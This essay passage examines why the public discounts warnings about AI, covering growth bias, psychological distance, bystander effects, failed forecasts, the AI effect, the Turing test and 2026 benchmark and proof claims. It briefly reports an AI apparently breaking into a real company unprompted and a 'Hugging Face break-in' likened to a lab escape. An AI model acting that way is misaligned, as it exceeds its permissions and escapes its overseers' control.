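This explanation of the lag is plausible, but it rests mostly on analogy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) applies the bias to AI, arguing that a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic because the public has no intuitive grasp of the exponential growth it describes. The paper does not test this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public group gave nearly the same time horizon as the experts for the end of 2026, but expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks seven years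 later than the experts did. This hints at the bias, because people who underestimate doubling would answer that way, but so would people who expect progress to slow.

Most people have also never seen METR's figures, so they cannot have extrapolated them badly. To find out whether the bias affects views of AI, researchers could show people the figures in different forms. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of 122 people, participants greatly underestimated growth on an ordinary scale, but some predictions on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling looks like a straight line, came close to the target. Researchers could also use a falling series, such as the number of pieces someone would have to cut a 40-hour job into so that no piece was longer than an AI's horizon. That number was 40 in February 2025, 12 in August and four the following February.

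A straight line may even turn out to be the better guess. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fit METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and later flattens out. They find that growth has already started to slow. They present this as a sign that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not as a forecast of their own. Their note dates from February 2026, and later results count against an early ceiling, including November reports of models finishing tasks that take a working week. But every real process of this kind levels off eventually, and a person who expects that is not making the mistake Wagenaar and Sagaria described.

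### Psychological distance

Psychological distance is how far off an event feels in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that people think about distant events more abstractly than about near ones. In a 2002 experiment, they and Michael Sagristano asked students to imagine events such as a camping trip, either that weekend or months away, and to group the things they might need. Students who imagined the later trip used fewer, broader groups.

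An AI catastrophe seems distant in several ways. It has no date, nothing like it has ever happened, and its victim is "humanity" rather than anyone in particular. But Trope and Liberman's theory is about how concretely people think, which doesn't by itself show that they worry less, since people can be terrified of abstract things such as hell.

Danger can also feel far away because it seems unlikely. According to *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), people in Sweden tended to think transformative AI unlikely. Someone who thinks that will not feel any closer to the danger after hearing that it could arrive in 2030. The survey had a response rate of only 25% and preceded the events of 2026.

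In three experiments with 10,800 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that talk of extinction did not draw attention away from present harms such as bias (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). The University of Zurich reports that participants distinguished clearly between abstract scenarios and tangible problems and took the tangible ones particularly seriously. The theory of psychological distance would predict this. However, biased software already exists and extinction is only a possibility, so participants may simply have been judging how likely each was.

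The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of time more directly. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 US adults, randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by a certain date, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth group read no date. If distance in time kept people calm, the 2026 group should have been the most worried.

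Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing a job, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). None of the dates had much effect on support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income. The differences between the dates may be due to chance, since the overall rise in worry was modest. But Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible. If so, moving a date closer makes the danger feel nearer but the warning harder to believe. That would be a serious problem for anyone who expects a disaster within a year.

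A vivid experience may work better than a date. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI system created a personalised simulation of a long-term risk. One risk concerned science funding and the other cyberattacks on satellites. The researchers compared the simulation with a text by experts and with a task in which people wrote about an unrelated topic:

| Effect of the simulation, in standard deviations | Compared with the experts' text | Compared with the unrelated task |
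|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: support for the policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: support for the policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.8 standard deviations is large. The average person who tried the simulation felt closer to the risk than about 79% of those who wrote about something else. Both simulations had about the same effect on closeness, but only the one about satellites clearly changed what people wanted done, so feeling close to a risk is not always enough to change someone's mind about policy. The satellite simulation may have succeeded because it taught people something. About a third of the comments on what had worked described discovering a hidden dependence or vulnerability, such as the reliance of everyday payments on satellites. These experiments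 did not cover risks from AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers attribute the weak response to extinction messages to people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth, their reluctance to think about death, and the difficulty of relating an AI takeover to their own lives. The test only ranked the messages, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. People can also believe a message but not act on it because they see nothing useful to do.

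### The smoke-filled room

People also judge danger by watching each other. In an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, students were filling in a questionnaire in a waiting room when smoke began coming through a wall vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two of the researchers' assistants, who glanced at it and carried on writing.

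Latané and Darley also put three ordinary students in the room together. If each had reported the smoke with the same 75% probability as a student alone, regardless of the others, the chance that at least one of the three would do so is

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. The students probably looked around to see whether the others were alarmed while trying to seem calm themselves, and so reassured one another. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, which happens when people privately doubt something but wrongly believe everyone else accepts it.

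Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues that people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he says he cannot recall a single alarm that turned out to mean a fire, and that smoke under a door would be better evidence of one. People still leave when an alarm sounds because they know nobody will laugh at them.

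Yudkowsky thinks no event will make it clear to everyone that AGI is near. Even the inventors of a technology, he points out, often fail to see how close it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away. The physicist Enrico Fermi doubted in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was possible, and he ran the first one three years later. Yudkowsky expects each new achievement in AI to look impressive, but he also expects researchers to disagree about whether it means AGI is near, so anyone who reacts early will risk looking silly.

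Whether the summer of 2026 proves him right depends partly on what he meant by a fire alarm. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* defines it as an event that people widely agree means AGI is coming soon. The article distinguishes this from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a lab, which is very nearly what happened in the Hugging Face break-in. Its example of a fire alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if people had agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, but no such agreement followed, just as none had when AI beat the best human players at chess and Go.

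On AGI, then, Yudkowsky has been right so far. Neither the break-in nor the calls for a slowdown made specialists agree on when AGI will arrive. His theory is also hard to refute, because any event people disagree about supports it.

His account of why people stay quiet fits the public less well. Most Americans told pollsters in the autumn that they were worried, as many had in the spring, before any AI company's chief executive had called for slower development. But answering an anonymous survey is much easier than being the first person to leave a room. The polls do not show whether people would raise the subject at work or change their plans because of it.

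To test for pluralistic ignorance, researchers have to ask people what they think others believe. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked AI research and policy experts how likely it was that computers with experiences of their own would exist by 2040, and what they thought the group's median answer would be. The median answer was 50%, but the experts' average guess was 32%. They may have been reluctant to admit to each other how soon they expected such machines. The study also gives other explanations, such as that people who expect digital minds soon were more likely to take part. It concerns conscious machines rather than dangerous ones, but similar questions about catastrophe would show whether experts or members of the public are hiding their alarm from their peers.

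### Sixty years of failed predictions

In a 2017 MetaFilter discussion of Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, since it had been "ten years away for much longer than I have been alive".

Early predictions about AI gave people reason to doubt later ones. In July 1958, the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple learning system designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After 50 attempts, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

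By 1973 the British government's research council had asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. He concluded that no part of it had made the impact its researchers had promised, and gave combinatorial explosion as one of the main reasons. A program that plans by checking every possible sequence of actions has to check b^n of them, where b is the number of choices at each step and n is the number of steps. In chess, with about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking ahead ten moves means checking 35¹⁰ sequences, or nearly three quadrillion. Researchers had also misjudged exponential growth, in this case in the difficulty of the task, and programs that had done well on toy problems failed on real ones.

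Britain cut most of its funding for AI after Lighthill's report, and the US Defense Department also reduced its support in the 1970s. Money returned in the 1980s for "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from specialists. It disappeared again when many of these programs proved expensive to maintain. People in the field call these slumps "AI winters".

Most of these failed predictions were promises rather than warnings, but they still give people a reason to discount warnings. Most of the feared disasters require very capable machines, and for decades experts wrongly said such machines were coming. No experiment seems to have tested how much this history affects the public today, and probably few people have heard of Lighthill. But people may still have the general impression that AI is always about to arrive, even if they don't know the details.

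The history of failed predictions is better evidence about how long AI progress takes than about what AI can eventually do. The perceptron was an early neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Machines can now talk, see and write. Simon's deadline of 1985 was badly wrong, but his prediction could still come true.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an analysis, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked. Simon's 1965 prediction of 20 years fits this pattern. So do two recent medians, 2047 in a 2023 survey of AI researchers and 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, each 24 years ahead. But the distance has not stayed constant throughout. In a similar survey of researchers in 2022, the median was 2060, so it moved 13 years earlier in one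 year, when a constant distance would have moved it one year later.

Forecasts about specific tests, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress, as in the 2022 tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters also underestimated progress in a contest for 2023, and that experts underestimated it by even more. Grand predictions can fail even as AI beats forecasts on tests, because passing a test is much easier than doing any work a person can do. Someone who remembers only one of these records will conclude that AI always disappoints or that it always surprises.

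### Disagreement and advertising

Experts give very different answers about how worried to be, and they can disagree widely even on a well-defined question. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a prize of a million dollars.

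Such disagreement makes it easy to ignore the whole subject until the experts have made up their minds. But a person who cannot tell which experts are right should give each side some weight. Suppose one group gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and another gives practically none. Someone who thinks the first group has only a one in five chance of being right should still put the risk at about

0.2 × 10% = 2%

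which would be alarming for a flight or an operation. Expert disagreement is a reason to be less sure of the danger, but it does not justify treating the danger as zero.

People may also suspect that warnings are advertising. A company that says its product could end civilisation is also promoting how powerful it is, and strict regulation might hurt smaller rivals more. About a quarter of Americans in the Politico poll saw the warnings as marketing. But companies also have reasons to play down danger, since frightened voters could demand a pause and frightened customers could go elsewhere, so self-interest alone doesn't show whether a company is exaggerating the danger or understating it.

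A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up to make it. A researcher who resigns from a well-paid job over safety gives better evidence of sincerity than a chief executive who mentions extinction while raising money. But the resignation only shows that the researcher believes the warning, which could still be wrong.

### When is doubt reasonable?

People on both sides of the debate about AI risk tend to explain each other's beliefs by psychology. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses the reasoning of people who speak about AI risk. Six of them blamed complacency and denial for delaying work on safety. On the other side, two traced fear of extinction to fiction and culture, and one traced it to men's anxiety about losing status to a cleverer machine. Any of these explanations may be true of some people, but none of them shows how dangerous AI is.

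The public arguably has good reasons for caution that don't depend on psychology. Ordinary people cannot inspect a frontier model. Those who can mostly work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access, and Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from METR's report. Grand predictions about AI have been failing since the 1950s, and experts still disagree. Meanwhile, rents and hospital waiting times are certain to matter this year. A careful person would therefore discount what she hears about AI and give most of her limited attention to problems she understands.

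This is a strong argument for putting a low probability on any particular warning. It is weaker as an argument for doing nothing. If p is the chance of a disaster, L the loss and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking when

pL > C

At a probability of 2%, a precaution is worth taking if the loss it would prevent is more than 50 times the loss it causes. This is why people are right to leave a building when the alarm sounds, even though most alarms are false. Leaving takes only a few minutes. Slowing down AI could lead to far greater losses, including medical discoveries that come too late for some patients, and nobody knows which precautions would work. So two people who agree on the probability can still disagree about what to do.

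Prudent and biased sceptics may give a pollster the same answer, but they should behave differently. A prudent sceptic doubts promises and warnings equally. An investor who buys AI shares because he expects superintelligence, but dismisses the same companies' warnings as hype, is not basing his doubts on the record of failed predictions. A prudent sceptic also trusts outside testers more than a company's publicity, and can say what would change her mind. If she said in 2024 that she would start to worry when an AI system broke into a real company without being told to, she should have started worrying in July 2026, when that happened.

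Exponential growth bias can be tested more specifically. Researchers could show sceptics METR's figures, work out for them where steady doubling leads, and ask for new forecasts. Those who had only misjudged the arithmetic should forecast earlier dates. Sceptics who expect progress to slow, for instance because of the cost of computing power, already know where doubling leads, so their forecasts should not change much.

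The available surveys do not follow individuals closely enough to show which kind of sceptic is more common. The public group's estimate of AI's impact by 2040 hardly moved in nine months while the specialists' rose, which looks like inertia, though the public group may have seen the same news and found it unconvincing. Menon and Zhang's participants may have ignored the early dates out of stubbornness, or because they had good reason to doubt them. In March 2024, some of them read that AI might replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, but most teachers and nurses still had their jobs when 2026 began.

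The same tests apply to people who are alarmed. Someone who moves her predicted date for catastrophe earlier after every impressive new model, but never later after a disappointing one, is not following the evidence either.

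## Why does a task stop counting as intelligence once a machine can do it?

Once a machine can do something that used to take human intelligence, people often decide that the task never needed intelligence. This tendency, called the AI effect, may help explain why someone can watch AI improve for years and still feel that nothing important has happened. But people can also have good reasons to change their minds about how much intelligence a task requires. Playing chess well turned out to need much less general ability than many experts had expected, and the same may be true of some of the tests that AI passed in 2026.

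### Who described it first?

In *Adages and Coinages*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler says that in about 1970 he remarked, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", and that people misquote him. The popular version is "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", which is almost exactly how Douglas Hofstadter printed it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

The popular version of Tesler's remark is about which programs people call AI. Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its intelligence, and who conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence. These habits are different, because someone can stop calling her phone's voice recognition "AI" without ever feeling that it threatened her idea of humanity.

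*Machines Who Think* (McCorduck, 1979), a history of AI, describes critics who said "That's not thinking" every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers. Rodney Brooks, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), offered an explanation in 2002, saying that people call a system just a computation once they understand how it works.

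All three were in the field or close to it and thought it deserved more credit than it got, but none of them measured what the public thought. Alan Turing, by contrast, predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century the general public would have no qualms about saying that computers think, according to *The Trouble with the Turing Test* in The New Atlantis. McCorduck later came close to agreeing with him. She wrote on the website Edge that whether machines can think was a burning question from the 1960s through the 1980s, until the answer became "Of course".

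### Chess and Go

Before computers could play chess well, many experts thought that playing it well would require something like a mind. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus offered an explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. The MIT researcher Seymour Papert dismissed it as a muddle in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an essay reproduced by Daily Papert. In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

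Some AI programmers had lost interest in chess by 1984. Bolter (1984) wrote that programs could defeat any amateur, but that AI programmers found the game "too mechanical and specialized" and wanted their machines to do more.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and critics said it had won by brute force. Some arithmetic supports them. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or N = 3.6 × 10¹⁰ in three minutes. If each position offers b = 35 legal moves, checking every possibility lets the machine look ahead

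n = ln N / ln b ≈ 6.8

moves, counting both players' moves. A program can also skip a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line worse than one it has already examined. At best, this cuts the number of positions from bⁿ to about b^(n/2), which doubles the depth to nearly 14 moves. That was enough to beat Kasparov, with the help of chess knowledge that the programmers had built in. But nothing in the procedure would have helped Deep Blue to talk about poetry.

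The Asian board game Go seemed harder for computers than chess. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so the same search would reach only four or five moves ahead, or about nine with perfect skipping. Two months after Kasparov's defeat, The New York Times quoted an astrophysicist who thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. In March 2016, 19 years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned from human games and from playing against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

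The psychologist Erik Santoro recalls in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) that when AlphaGo's victories came up, people around him and fellow psychologist Benoît Monin often seemed defensive and turned the conversation to what AI could not yet do. Monin adds that people dismissed every new advance as "just mimicry and pattern matching".

If people said this about AlphaGo, the complaint was odd, because critics of Deep Blue had objected that it searched through moves by force and did not recognise patterns as a grandmaster does. A machine that does recognise patterns should have satisfied them. However, these accounts are two researchers' memories of conversations, and the people who belittled AlphaGo may not have been the ones who belittled Deep Blue.

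### The Turing test

Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", as American Heritage quotes him, and proposed a game to replace it. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about 50 years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes.

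Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's imitation game with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific. Each questioner chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which was the human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in two ways. One version got little more than an instruction to convince the questioner that it was human. The other also got a persona, a nerdy and introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops and does not pretend to know much about the world. For comparison, the researchers included an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the questioner took the program for the human:

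| Program | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Questioners who could not tell the program from a person would choose it as the human half the time. In both groups, the questioners chose GPT-4.5 with its persona significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Turing predicted that questioners would be right no more than 70% of the time, so a program needs to fool them only 30% of the time to meet his prediction. Overall, GPT-4.5 and Llama did so even without a persona, about 25 years later than he expected.

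Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine is, not intelligence directly. Their questioners mostly made small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind of question Turing had in mind. Verdicts were most often right when the questioner judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. The AI effect seems to have changed the test itself, since knowing too much looked suspicious in 2025, though ignorance is what would have given a machine away in 1950.

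### Explained, or renamed

Brooks's explanation has serious defenders. A critic in The American Scholar argues from the old principle that a computer "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". On this view, a computer's impressive feat shows only that people have worked out how to instruct it, and the machine does no thinking.

But if explaining a process were enough to show that it isn't intelligent, a full explanation of the brain would show that people aren't intelligent either. The argument also fits Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote its search procedure, much better than it fits a language model. Nobody wrote down how GPT-4.5 should imitate a teenager, and its makers cannot explain most of what it does in detail. Saying that such models "just predict the next word" describes the task they train on, but not what they have to learn to do it well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president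 at Google, argues that predicting text requires a good deal of knowledge about the world.

A technique can also stop counting as AI because it gets another name. *Lord of the Robots*, published in MIT Technology Review in April 2002, describes Brooks walking into his office and ordering the computer to turn on the lights. The lights came on only when he tried again, speaking more clearly into a small microphone. Voice control was a showpiece at what was then the largest AI laboratory in the world. Today millions of people control their lights by voice at home and think of it as using Alexa or Siri.

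Brooks had already complained in *The relationship between matter and life* (2001) that people called AI and artificial life failures for not living up to their grandiose promises, even though engineers might have used artificial evolution to design the turbines of the latest aeroplanes. If successful techniques leave the field and take new names, the field keeps only its unsolved problems and will always look like a failure. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced against machines, since a person who says "Siri" may be just as impressed as one who says "AI".

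Renaming is probably less common now. Companies call as many products "AI" as they can. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the leading laboratories, unlike earlier researchers, are trying to collapse the boundary between machine and human intelligence.

### When the test was a poor one

In people, abilities tend to occur together. Someone who plays chess at a high level can usually also recognise a coffee cup, cross a room without falling over and follow a conversation, so it was natural to assume that a machine that played chess well could do other things too.

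The roboticist Hans Moravec explained in 1988 why this assumption fails. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Evolution has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without noticing how hard it is. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it difficult mainly because they are not very good at it. Brooks suggested that early researchers had defined intelligence as whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging".

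The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose someone in 1960 gave a 10% chance that a future chess machine would have general intelligence. She thought such a machine would win the world championship with 90% probability if it had general intelligence and 5% if it did not. When it won, she should have raised her 10% to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

But if she had learned by then that fast search alone would win 60% of the time, the same victory should have raised it only to about 14%. So she would be right to be less impressed in 1997 than she had expected to be in 1960.

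Chess is still a useful test despite this reasoning. A machine with general intelligence ought to be able to learn the game, so if a machine can't, that is evidence against its having general intelligence, even though playing well is only weak evidence for it.

Newell called Moravec's paradox a myth. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks it mainly reflects what AI researchers find worth working on, and that it cannot predict which problems will be hard for machines. Researchers have little reason to study tasks that are easy or hopeless for both people and machines, so they focus on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Some of the paradox is also out of date, since computers now routinely recognise faces.

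### Protecting what is human

The best experimental evidence for Tesler's version of the AI effect comes from Santoro and Monin. They listed 20 human attributes. AI shared ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. About 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

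In the main test, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin found the same pattern in four experiments with nearly 5,000 people altogether, all before ChatGPT appeared. In one of them, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect.

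The researchers had also expected people to play down the attributes that machines share, but those who read about AI considered logic and language just as essential to being human as the other participants did. The experiments therefore support only part of what Tesler described, since people who thought about AI put more weight on love and humour but no less on logic. Santoro and Monin also asked what makes us human, not what counts as intelligence. A person can believe that kindness is more essential to being human than calculation and still think that a machine is intelligent.

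An experiment on art comes closer to showing a double standard. In *Defending humankind* (2023), people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. They found it less creative and felt less awe, especially if they believed only humans can be creative. Since the artwork was the same, the difference must come from what people believed about its maker. This may be reasonable, because many people value art partly for the effort and experience behind it.

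Other studies found nearly the reverse, that people who encounter a capable machine may think less of humanity instead of raising the bar for it. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, a developmental psychologist who writes as pilyoung describes a study in which contact with ChatGPT made people doubt that human thinking and feeling were unique. PsyPost reports on researchers who proposed that AI with apparent emotions could make actual people seem less human.

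It is also unclear whether the public is especially prone to the AI effect. In Pew's survey, four in ten US adults thought AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years, while about half of the experts called this unlikely. The effect may be stronger among people who debate AI professionally.

### Was the new criterion there beforehand?

When a machine does a task that was thought to require intelligence, some people change the criterion to avoid conceding that the machine is intelligent, while others change it because they have learned that the test was bad. The two can be hard to distinguish. One way is to check whether anyone stated the new criterion before the machine met the old one.

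An objection to using a task as a test of intelligence is more credible if people raised it before a machine succeeded at the task. The objections to chess mostly meet this standard, since AI programmers had called it too specialised by 1984, 13 years before Deep Blue won. Objections to the Turing test meet it more easily, because philosophers were arguing by 1964 that human judges are too easy to fool. Dismissing a machine's win at Go as "just pattern matching" is less credible, unless someone said before 2016 that a machine could win that way and that it wouldn't count.

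This test only shows when to be suspicious, since an old criterion can be foolish and a new one correct. Sometimes nobody sees a criterion's weakness until a machine exploits it. The test also has to be applied to one person at a time. If Ann always thought chess was trivial, she can dismiss Deep Blue without being inconsistent, even if Bob thought chess was the highest form of intellect. A field with enough people like Ann will always have many critics, even if none of them ever changes her mind.

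A criterion for intelligence should also be possible to meet. Time's *The Mind in the Machine* distinguishes people from machines by saying that "a machine is an answer, and we are a question". No machine could meet that criterion, because nobody could tell if it had. McCorduck remarked that machines don't yet think like Einstein, "but then neither do most people", so the criterion should also be one that ordinary people meet.

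### ARC-AGI-3

These questions became urgent in September 2026 because of ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small computer games. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public and says people can solve all of them.

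On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software around the model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compress long conversations.

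The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none". Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large improvement.

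A person playing the games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago and doesn't have to reconstruct it from notes. The adapter arguably gives the model the same ability, so the higher score shouldn't be dismissed as a trick. But comparing models from different companies requires testing each under the same conditions.

ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It says it made clear when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not inventing an excuse afterwards. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks. The foundation also admits it was wrong to expect that AI would continue to need many more actions than people to solve a game. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

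The foundation proposed testing open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself after Astra's result, and is now considering how to do so. These may be excellent tests of what AI can do next, but few people would do well on either, so a machine could fail both and still match most people.

### Do present systems have general intelligence?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch that people might one day say AGI arrived around this time and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, so nobody can check whether they are right. Both run companies that profit from excitement about AI.

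Agüera y Arcas makes a better argument, first published with the computer scientist Peter Norvig in 2023, that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but they were general because people could ask them to do almost anything. By that standard, AGI arrived years ago, and people who now demand more are confusing general intelligence with superhuman intelligence.

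Two people who were using the term AGI long before companies took it up disagree with him. Joscha Bach says a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet and would learn much better than we do from much less. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Bach's complaint about learning is close to ARC Prize's definition. Goertzel's objection is weaker than it sounds, because a machine that could do everything he can would be a strong candidate for AGI.

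The dispute intensified on 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, two independent groups had checked it and said they had "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

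*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who called a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result "named, in advance" as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. A warning sign named in advance is the right kind of evidence, but his example needs more support. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* mentions that Bostrom wrote about the hypothesis in 2014, in a scenario where an AI turns the solar system into computers to prove it. The scenario illustrates what a single-minded machine might do, but it doesn't imply that any machine able to find a proof must be dangerous.

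Meta's Alexandr Wang went further. He called the proof the pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment and wrote that a lack of "raw intelligence" was not what held models back in other fields, Hindustan Times reports in *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. His reasoning, like people's reasoning about chess before 1997, assumes that a machine that can do what the cleverest people find hardest can do everything else.

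Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, explicitly compares the result to Deep Blue. He argues that Alpöge guided the work for months, and that it relied on Lean and a huge library of mathematics with no equivalent in other fields. He says he predicted in 2024 that AI would advance most where a computer can check the answers, so his objection predates the result. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had also chosen ten very different tasks and agreed that an AI succeeding at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. This is the best example of a sceptic saying in advance what would count as evidence.

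One weakness in the comparison with Deep Blue is that Claude is hard to call special-purpose. IBM built Deep Blue to play chess and it could do nothing else, while people also use Claude to write software and answer letters.

The proof's methods could still show whether it resembles Deep Blue's victory. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because solving them almost certainly takes either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Two days after the proof's release, Marcus had heard of no new techniques in it, but mathematicians will need months to study it. If they find only known methods applied on a vast scale, the problem was a poorer test of originality than Tao thought, but new ideas or connections would make the result much harder to dismiss as brute force.

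Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the excitement over an AI's mathematical feat with a version of Moravec's paradox. In a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, yet no car can drive itself everywhere, and no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. He had used the same example for years, so he was not changing his standard in response to the new result. Other users replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

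On balance, present systems are general in Agüera y Arcas's sense and fall short of the stricter definitions. A model that can prove theorems, write software and pass for a teenager is not narrow. But none of the models Epoch AI tried met its standard for employees, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires much more than that.

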